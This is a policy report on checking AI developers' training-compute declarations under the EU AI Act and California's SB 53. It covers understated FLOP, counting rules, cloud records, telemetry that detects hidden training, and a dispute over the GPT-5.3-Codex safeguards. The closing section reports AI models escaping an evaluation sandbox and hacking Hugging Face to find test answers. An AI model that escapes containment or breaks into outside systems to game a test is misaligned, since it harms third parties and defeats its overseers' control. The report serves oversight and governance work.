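Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 8,192 H100 chips for 64 days. This takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by either formula. The developer wants to report 0.95 × 10^25 and needs to change only two of the inputs.

| | What happened | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 250 billion | 250 billion |
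| Training tokens | 12 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Utilisation | 40.4% | 21.3% |
| Compute from the hardware | 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.95 × 10^25 |
| Compute from the model | 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.95 × 10^25 |

The two false estimates agree exactly. A utilisation of 21.3% is poor but within the usual range. The parameter count is true, so evaluators who examine the weights will find nothing wrong, and the chip-hours will match the electricity bill. Even if the regulator obtained the true figure of 1.8 × 10^25, it would be only 1.9 times the reported one, and honest estimates can differ by that much. The tenfold rule is far too lenient here, since it would pass a report of 0.95 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, a quarter of that model's real compute.

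The Commission's guidelines set a much stricter standard for the developer, whose estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 0.95 × 10^25 therefore allows for a true value of up to 1.24 × 10^25, and 1.8 × 10^25 is far outside that range. This report's opening example, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 reported as 9 × 10^24, is just outside the margin, at 33%. Both reports are therefore wrong by the law's standard, but comparing estimates is too imprecise to expose either. The AI Office can also use the margin to decide where to look first, because an honest report of any figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could belong to a run above the threshold.

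A regulator can deter this lie with a noisy estimate that it uses only to choose whom to investigate. Suppose it estimates compute from data the developer can't alter, such as power readings. Suppose also that 95% of its estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If it investigates whenever its estimate is more than twice the reported figure, it will investigate 44% of runs like this one and 2.5% of honest ones. If it waited until its estimate was more than ten times the reported figure, it would investigate about one in a million runs like this one. With the twofold threshold, if half of the investigations of liars ended in a fine, the chance of a penalty would be 22%. That is more than the 8.3% needed to deter the large developer in the earlier example with the maximum fine, but much less than the 83% needed with a tenth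 of that fine.

Raw logs make the investigation much more likely to succeed. A training run proceeds in steps, and the log records the time, number of tokens and model's error for each one. If each step covers 16 million tokens, as in Llama's training, the run in the example took 750,000 steps of about seven seconds. The false version has about 395,000 steps of 14 seconds. To make the log match the false version, the developer would have to remove almost half of the steps, stretch the times between the others and alter the matching saved copies of the model. The engineers running the training would probably notice, and EU law protects them if they report it. An official with some experience could also ask why the chips ran at half the speed that Meta got from the same type of chip.

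Invoices also help because a company other than the developer issues them. An invoice for 12.5 million chip-hours doesn't show utilisation, but at any utilisation above 22.5%, those hours come to more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer claiming to be below the threshold therefore has to show that its utilisation was unusually low. Developers that own their chips have no such invoice, but they will have electricity bills.

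Faced with the invoice, the developer could change its story, admitting to a utilisation of 40% but saying that only 6.6 million of the hours went into the model and the other 5.9 million into experiments it later abandoned. Compute for abandoned experiments does not count towards the threshold. The claim would be hard to dismiss, because honest developers also spend a lot on experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Denain and Wu, describes the final run as the last step in a long process that also includes trials at various scales, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

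### Accurate records, favourable counting

A developer that reports every job accurately can still understate its training compute by leaving some jobs out of the total. Inventing a utilisation rate is lying, but a developer that omits jobs may only be applying a rule that suits it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its recital 111 mentions pre-training (the first and usually longest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

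In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, agrees with the Commission on several points. Both would count every operation equally, whatever the number format, and leave out operations that chips repeat to save memory. The utilisation figure in the hardware formula therefore has to exclude those repeated operations too.

The Commission and the Forum both also leave out discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer tries and abandons. The Commission reasons that such work improves the final model only through what people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues agree. Critics of the Forum's rules object that excluding discarded branches and repeated operations lets developers hide large parts of their work from regulators. They want an itemised account of development, though they too would accept reasonable estimates and would leave out the compute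 behind existing open resources. The exclusion is open to abuse, as the critics say, and an itemised account would reduce that abuse without changing which compute is counted. Counting every failed experiment would penalise companies for trying things out, and the total would be a poorer guide to what the finished model can do.

The rules differ more on synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate such data if the data are not publicly accessible, including the samples it throws away. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out because the data can be reused for other models and auditors can hardly tell where they came from, though they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it. The amounts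 can be large. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, estimates that synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls this an extreme case. Oddly, the Commission's rule would also let a developer close to the threshold publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate them.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can save more compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. A company could therefore use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, distil it into a student using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and truthfully declare that the student is below the threshold. If the teacher stays inside a laboratory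 outside the EU, the AI Act may not apply to it either.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, clearly counts when it changes the model's parameters. But the model may generate many answers that it never learns from, and a developer that applied the formula 6 × P × D only to the tokens behind updates would leave out the compute used to generate them. The compute for training a reward model, a separate model that grades the answers, does not count under the Commission's guidelines. According to Epoch AI, the compute for training models to reason in this way was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, so how developers count it now affects a large part of the total.

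The following example shows how much the rule can matter. All the amounts are invented, and the developer records every one of them correctly.

| Use of compute | FLOP | Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, with all generated answers | 1.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
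| Private synthetic data, with rejected samples | 2.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Discarded branches | 1.5 × 10^25 | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher model | 4 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 | Unclear | 0.85 × 10^25 |

The model is above the threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under the rule its own outside experts proposed. Including the discarded branches would bring the total to 2.6 × 10^25, and including the teacher as well would bring it to 6.6 × 10^25. The highest possible total is more than nine times the pre-training figure alone, so the choice of rule can change the total by much more than the factor of two between honest estimates.

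Combined models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single larger one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute and say that regulators may have to reconsider the rule if anyone does. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute behind all the combined weights counts.

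The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, whereas the Commission allows 30%. The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months, and might let them choose which is best.

The total can also matter to companies that modify another developer's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Overstating the original figure raises that threshold, which benefits the modifying company, so a regulator can't assume that every error will be an understatement.

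### What to attest before the rule is settled

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists verifiability after training as one advantage of compute thresholds, but also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. These points are compatible because the inputs to a compute total are easier to verify than the total itself. For example, a regulator can establish that a job ran on 8,192 chips for 64 days before anyone has decided whether the job counts toward the total.

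This is the best argument for starting with attestation now. The developer would record each job's chips, running time, token count and purpose, and deposit a fingerprint of the records every week or month. If the Commission later changed its rule on synthetic data, it could recalculate the total from the same records. The deposits would also make it harder to relabel jobs. The developer in the table above could get below the threshold by describing its 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data as a failed experiment, since the guidelines exclude experiments whose results the developer discards.

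The original label could also be false, but the developer can provide evidence of what happened to a supposedly discarded branch's results. If each entry includes fingerprints of the weights and data at the start and end of the job, an auditor can trace the released model back through the jobs that produced it. If the branch's weights were used in the released model, they would appear in that trace. The auditor would still have to check that the fingerprints matched the actual files, and a developer could try to break the trail by altering the files slightly between jobs.

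Attesting to total compute is much less useful while the rule for counting it is unsettled. A signed statement, or even a cryptographic proof, that training took less than 10^25 FLOP is only as informative as its definition of training. The developer with the distilled student could provide a valid proof for 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the proof covered only pre-training, the developer in the table could also provide one, for 7 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it is above the threshold under the Commission's rule.

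Unclear rules also weaken penalties, because a developer that left reinforcement learning out of its compute total can deny intent or negligence by saying that it read the rule differently. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the AI Act. But the Commission does expect developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which helps distinguish a different reading of the rule from a false statement. If a developer writes "we excluded all generated answers", the Commission can correct that choice. Reporting a utilisation of 21.3% when the developer's own logs show 40.4% is a false statement of fact, whichever counting rule applies.

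The Commission's rule is already clear enough to settle most of the entries in the table. It would be worth asking developers near the threshold now for an itemised list that also shows the excluded jobs, and leaving the disputed items for later. This would take developers little work, since Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to already keep careful accounts of such an expensive resource.

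### The objection that compute no longer tracks capability

The threshold rests on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and hence potentially more dangerous, so verifying a developer's compute figure is worthwhile only if that link holds. Epoch AI's article argues that it has weakened. Pre-training used to make up 90% to 99% of training compute, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Reasoning training then brought large gains with little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model on which it was probably based. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A model's abilities in use also depend on tools such as web search, which training FLOP counts do not include.

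Better methods let models trained below a fixed compute threshold match earlier models trained above it, even if the mix of training stages stays the same. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 10^25 did when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is almost four times the threshold, ranked second of the 67 models that Epoch AI was tracking at its release and has since fallen to 169th of 248.

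Defenders of thresholds reply that compute was never supposed to measure danger precisely. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study), Heim and Koessler (2024) would use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and tests of the model to decide what safeguards it needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Epoch AI's article accepts part of this defence. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the most expensive models.

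Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that neither the European nor the American threshold had a clear scientific basis. Responding in 2025, Erben and colleagues concede that small models will catch up with the abilities of older, larger ones. But they argue that the Commission can designate a dangerous small model on other grounds, so the threshold only has to cover the most advanced models, ideally the top 10 to 20. They also admit that thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving the same base models with very little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time.

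Alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A threshold based on benchmark scores would measure ability more directly, but a regulator could apply it only after training. It would also give developers a reason to make their models fail the tests on purpose, which may be harder to prove than a false number of chip-hours. A threshold based on spending would need adjusting as chip prices fall, and there would be disputes over whether salaries and experiments count.

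The case for using thresholds as a filter is convincing for the largest models but much weaker near 10^25 FLOP, where developers have a reason to lie. A model at 1.05 × 10^25 is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.95 × 10^25, and both are now far from the frontier. If the Commission suspects that a report just below the line is false, it may do better to test the model and designate it for its capabilities than to spend months proving how many FLOP it took. It would still need to pursue some false figures, because developers that see others lie without consequences will take the Commission's later questions less seriously too.

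Raising the threshold would change which developers have a reason to understate their compute. To keep the threshold targeted at the top 10 to 20 models, the Commission would have to raise it about as fast as the largest training runs grow, which Erben and colleagues put at four to five times a year. The developers near the threshold would then be large companies, with higher maximum fines but also more money at stake in each release. They would gain less from understating compute, since a model at 1.8 times the threshold would fall below it within about five months anyway.

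## Training runs left out of the declaration

A cryptographic proof that a training run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP is still valid if the developer used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a second model in the same building and never declared it. To find undeclared runs, a regulator has to start with the chips and determine what they were used for.

Researchers call the check for undeclared training runs compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and a verifier checks it. The data centre then shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Much of the technology for checking such a register without seeing trade secrets doesn't exist yet, but inspectors with physical access can often do the check without it.

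### From a list of clusters to an unexplained remainder

The accounts start with a list of clusters, which are groups of linked chips that can work on one job. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters and undeclared uses of known clusters as separate problems. If the list omits clusters, even perfect logs from the known ones add little.

Governments have some experience with such lists. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report well-connected clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A tenth as many chips could reach three times the European threshold in 90 days, so a European list would need a much lower limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) mentions an EU rule with a lower limit, which requires data centres with at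 least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. At 700 watts per chip, that is enough for about 700 H100s. But an energy report doesn't show who used the chips, or for what.

China does more checking. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report their capacity every quarter, officials inspect a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check the electricity meters. The statistics express all capacity as theoretical peak speed, so they too show only how much compute a region has, not how it was used.

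Inspectors counting chips should test a sample of the machines as well as check their labels, because a developer could show them fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment this year of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors replica servers that did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers.

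Once it has the list, the regulator calculates the total chip-hours, subtracts the hours the developer can explain, and looks at what remains. Suppose a developer has one cluster of 10,000 H100s and the regulator examines 90 days. That is 2,160 hours, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and accounts for its chips as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
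|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 6.3 million | Training logs and saved copies of the model |
| Answering customers' requests | 7.5 million | Traffic and billing records |
| Smaller experiments | 1.6 million | Job logs |
| Idle time, repairs and restarts | 1.2 million | Power readings and fault reports |
| Unexplained | 5.0 million | None |
| Total | 21.6 million | |

The unexplained 5 million hours could have been used to train a second, undeclared model above the threshold, but only at high utilisation. They would provide 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40%, the rate in the declared run, which is below the threshold, and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 60%, the top of the usual range, which is just above it.

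The regulator asks about the gap, and the developer produces logs showing that 3.5 million of the hours went into fine-tuning an older model already known to the Commission. The remaining 1.5 million hours are too few for a separate run of 10^25 FLOP at any realistic utilisation. However, the declared model is only 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and about 0.7 million more chip-hours of training would take it over. To rule that out, the regulator would have to account for almost 97% of the cluster's time. Compute accounting is therefore much better at excluding a large secret run than at confirming a figure just under the threshold.

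A regulator could also run the calculation in FLOP, estimating the cluster's total output from power readings and subtracting the declared FLOP, but this could make an honest developer appear to be hiding compute. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilisation, so that nobody can gain hidden compute by running chips more efficiently than expected. If the regulator assumed 50% in this example, the declared run alone would appear to leave 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP missing, simply because the real rate was 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the utilisation a developer can achieve in practice, and even helping the developer reach it. With privileged access, it is easier to read the job logs, count in hours, and convert only the remainder into FLOP.

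All of this assumes that the explained hours are what the developer says they are. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference (running finished models for users) while the whole site is training one large model. In the earlier example, the 7.5 million hours of customer requests are the largest item and most need checking. A regulator could compare them with the number of requests customers paid for. It could also re-run a sample of the declared jobs, though that method has its own difficulties.

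### What cloud companies know about their customers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records of what they rent out. Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what those records contain.

| Record | Do cloud companies keep it? | What it can show | Can the customer distort it? |
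|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| The cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Roughly what kind of work it was, and how much | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory were | Some do | The same, more precisely | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
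| Code, data and training settings | No | Exactly what the customer trained or tested | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most useful of these for checking that the declaration covers every run. They exist whether or not the developer declares anything, and the cloud company has a strong incentive to record every hour because it wants to be paid. They give only an upper limit on compute, but that is what a regulator needs to determine whether an undeclared run was possible.

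The last row also matters for other false claims. A cloud company that can't see a customer's code and data can't tell whether anyone ran the biological-weapons test, so its records are little help in detecting skipped safety stages.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep their own records and give regulators high-level usage figures on request. The details would stay confidential unless there was an enforcement case. Regulators might require automatic reports only for very large training runs. A developer renting enough chips for a frontier model would also have to tell the provider how it planned to use them, and the provider would compare that statement with the actual usage and report any suspected violation. The provider could refuse to supply the chips until the developer showed that it had notified the authorities.

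In Europe, requiring cloud companies to report to the regulator would catch developers that never send a notification, which the AI Office otherwise has little chance of noticing. The office could not introduce this requirement alone, because it can demand records only from developers. A developer that is hiding a run will leave out the invoice for it, so cloud records are good evidence that the declaration includes every run only if the regulator gets them directly from the cloud company.

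### One run, several suppliers

A developer could rent compute from several companies so that none of them sees the whole run. Banks have the same problem with customers who split a large payment to avoid automatic reports. Heim and colleagues think a high threshold makes this impractical for AI. Each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten suppliers. Few companies in the world have that much capacity to rent.

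This argument was about the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and it fails for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer can split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between just two suppliers so that each sees less than 10^25. At 40% utilisation, the whole run takes about 8.4 million chip-hours, or 3,900 H100s for 90 days, which is an unremarkable order for a large cloud company today.

The remedy is to add up each customer's hours across all suppliers, so suppliers have to report customers well below the threshold. Cloud companies that exchanged this information would be telling competitors about their clients, which Heim and colleagues note could conflict with antitrust law. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality avoids most of that difficulty by collecting the figures and adding them up itself. Heim and colleagues also want suppliers to record how fast each customer could compute.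 A developer that trains a model in stages at different suppliers may stay below any limit on total computing at each one while renting far more computing speed than its declared work requires.

The sum is right only if the regulator knows which accounts belong to the same developer. To help establish this, cloud companies would identify which legal entity is renting the chips and who ultimately owns it. This is often called "know your customer", after the rules for banks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company filings for hidden links between firms, but rate such checks as only moderately effective. The checks take place before a sale, so they do not show what the customer does afterwards. For that, they suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer, which nobody yet does to enforce export controls.

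Identification need not burden ordinary customers. Very few companies rent thousands of AI chips for months, so a supplier can investigate each of them thoroughly, as banks do with their riskiest clients. The US government proposed identification rules for cloud companies in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. A regulator checking domestic developers would need the rules to cover domestic customers too.

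### Telling training from other work

If a cloud company knows how many hours a developer rented but not what the developer used them for, measurements of the chips can narrow down the possibilities, because training puts a characteristic load on them. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as just processing it, because adjusting the model requires extra calculations. Training on many chips also produces regular bursts of traffic between them.

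Earlier researchers used such signals to sort AI jobs by type of model with about 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, asked whether a chip is being used for training at all, which matters more to a regulator. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation and video processing. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. None of these reveals the model, its data or its code, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. They then trained a program to recognise the training jobs.

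The program classified 98.2% of the samples correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training, and 97.4% of what it labelled as training really was training. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the data and tested the program on it, accuracy was at least 99.4%.

They also tried to disguise training as something else over five rounds, improving the disguises and the program in turn. On machines with several chips, the program recognised at least 99.6% of the disguised training, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. It did worst when the person hiding the training had studied the inner workings of an earlier version, recognising between 43% and 87%. Large training runs need many chips working together, so the encouraging result on machines with several chips is the more relevant one for regulation.

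This experiment still differs from a real cluster in several ways. Its largest machine had eight chips. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers usually test such programs on jobs they have run themselves, which vary less than commercial work does, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's program classifies half a minute of activity at a time, so at the rate of 3.06% it would flag a chip that did only inference about 88 times a day. Averaging over days would remove most random errors, but it would not help with an unusual but innocent kind of work that the program misclassifies as training every time.

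The program can also identify the activity correctly while the developer's compute total is wrong. The chip runs inference when it generates answers for reinforcement learning or private synthetic data, but the Commission counts this work as training compute. If the developer in the example had put 2 million hours of it under "answering customers' requests", the measurements would match the label. Billing records would be a better check, since no customer would have paid for that work.

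A more basic limitation is that somebody has to take the readings honestly. If a developer rents its chips, it controls only its own software, and the cloud company can read the counters from outside. But a developer that owns the data centre controls all the software and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that in this case their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. For now, the method works best where a third party, such as a cloud company, can already take the readings.

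### Tax returns with and without a second source

Tax authorities have long compared what people declare with what others report about them. Employers report what they paid each employee, while a self-employed plumber reports their own earnings. Comparing declarations of the two kinds of income gives a rough idea of how much a regulator gains from a second source.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied tax compliance in Denmark using a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

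The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported (0.3% in a 2010 working-paper version of the study) and a great deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported (37%). Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on the income that third parties reported, presumably because there was hardly any evasion left to deter.

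The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not the kind of income people had, so some of the gap may reflect differences between employees and the self-employed. Audits also miss income that left no trace, such as cash wages that neither side reported, so the true rate for employees is probably above 0.3%. But these problems probably don't explain all of a gap this large. Many people seem to be unable to cheat, rather than unwilling, when somebody else has already reported the figure.

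The number of chip-hours an AI developer rents is the closest equivalent to a wage, because a third party can report it. If every cloud company reported these hours directly to the regulator, a developer would gain little by lying about them. The purpose of the hours is more like a self-employed person's business expenses, since only the developer knows whether 2 million hours went into a failed experiment or the released model. The regulator would still need audits, logs and measurements to check how the hours were used. With a good reporting system, a unit of 36 people could assign its few auditors to that work.

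### Owned, financed and foreign clusters

Heim and colleagues want the rules to treat a developer with its own data centre as a cloud provider to itself, so that it can't escape them by calling its use internal. The developer would then have to keep records, but they wouldn't come from an independent source. Heim and colleagues accept that the regulator may have to rely on whistleblowers and its own inspections instead.

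Third parties still have information about an owned data centre. The chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company knows how much power the site used. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees among the people who might know about an undeclared cluster. These sources let a regulator check the first half of the accounts, the number of chips and roughly how hard they worked. They help much less with the second half. In the example above, the electricity company could confirm that the chips were busy for most of the 90 days, but not whether they were serving customers or training a second model.

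Some cloud companies own part of the developer they supply. In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that such partners, for example Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A supplier with shares in a developer gains when the developer's model comes out sooner, whereas Danish employers rarely gain much when an employee evades tax.

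A separate penalty for the supplier would counter this. Suppose a supplier owns a quarter of a developer that gains €50 million from hiding a run. Its share is €12.5 million. If it faced a €100 million fine for a false report, a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Large cloud companies could pay far more than that, and they have other customers who rely on their records. However, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers but does not mention their suppliers. Heim and colleagues would go further and require a minimum of independence between suppliers and developers, using antitrust law to limit such partnerships if necessary.

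Clusters in other countries are the hardest to include. A foreign cloud company may have no duty to report to a European regulator, and local privacy law may forbid it to do so. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar problem with chips that foreign firms have resold. American officials can hardly trace those sales through records without the other government's help. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report to the government of the customer's home country, which could share the information with its allies. They also propose an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. They expect some countries to stay out and attract developers with lighter rules, as some have done with low taxes.

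Until such agreements exist, the AI Office could use its power over the developer to request, under Article 91, a list of every cluster the company used during the year, at home and abroad, with the owner of each. It could also ask for written permission to check the hours of use with those owners. A developer that wanted to hide a run in a foreign data centre would have to leave that data centre off the list. If the run came to light later, through an employee or a supplier's accounts, the Commission could prove that the answer was false without showing how many FLOP the run took.

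## Skipped safeguards: two California disputes of 2026

Invoices and electricity bills can expose a hidden training run, but they don't show whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities or monitored it during training. Claims about such safety work became legally binding in California on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, although both sides largely agreed on what the company had done. In November, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards, and also accused it of withholding records.

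### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Broadly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

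SB 53 separately forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own promises may still be in breach. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law also protects some employees who report dangers or breaches.

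California leaves most of a framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group in the February dispute, summed up the law as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, while anyone with the timesheets can check a promise of "a red-team exercise of at least 200 hours before release". Unlike some other state laws and bills, SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor, who might object to vague wording.

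### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify its models' risks and set safeguards for them. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

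OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require the safeguards for this model. It didn't claim that they were in place. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said that the safety report was meant to clarify it.

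The two readings lead to different conclusions only for a model that has high cybersecurity risk but not long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the Midas Project's reading, the release broke the framework whatever the autonomy tests showed, while under OpenAI's, compliance depends on whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy.

The parties also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the model lacked it, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

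If OpenAI had produced perfect evidence of its testing, including a signed log of every proxy evaluation, a fingerprint of the exact weights and a cryptographic proof that no result had been altered, the Attorney General would have known for certain that the tests took place and that this model got these scores. Nobody had seriously disputed either point. The evidence would not have settled what the framework required, and the tests would still have been proxies for autonomy rather than measurements of it.

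Other internal records might have helped more by showing how OpenAI understood its promise before the release. The "in conjunction with" reading would look sincere if the Safety Advisory Group's minutes had used it months earlier, but like an excuse if it first appeared after staff noticed that the safeguards wouldn't be ready. The Attorney General, unlike the Midas Project, can demand such minutes. An early fingerprint would help here too, because a memo explaining what a framework means is as easy to backdate as a test log.

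Critics thought the ambiguity was an excuse. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI had to clarify them first. The Midas Project's argument is stronger, because a developer that may interpret its framework on the day of a release can choose a reading that the new model satisfies.

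A regulator could prevent most of these disputes by asking developers to list, before training ends, which test result triggers each safeguard and who decides in doubtful cases. A test might become too easy, or a developer might choose lenient triggers, so developers would need room to revise the list. But each revision would have a date and a stated reason, and the regulator would see it before the model went on sale.

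OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The suit the office brought nine months later is mainly about other events and cites other laws on its first page, so it is unlikely to establish what the disputed passage means.

### The November suit against OpenAI

The November suit grew out of the attack on Hugging Face in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the attack. The company was measuring how good its models were at hacking and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw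 in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but KQED explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, so an escape that threatened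 only OpenAI's own machines might still have gone unreported.

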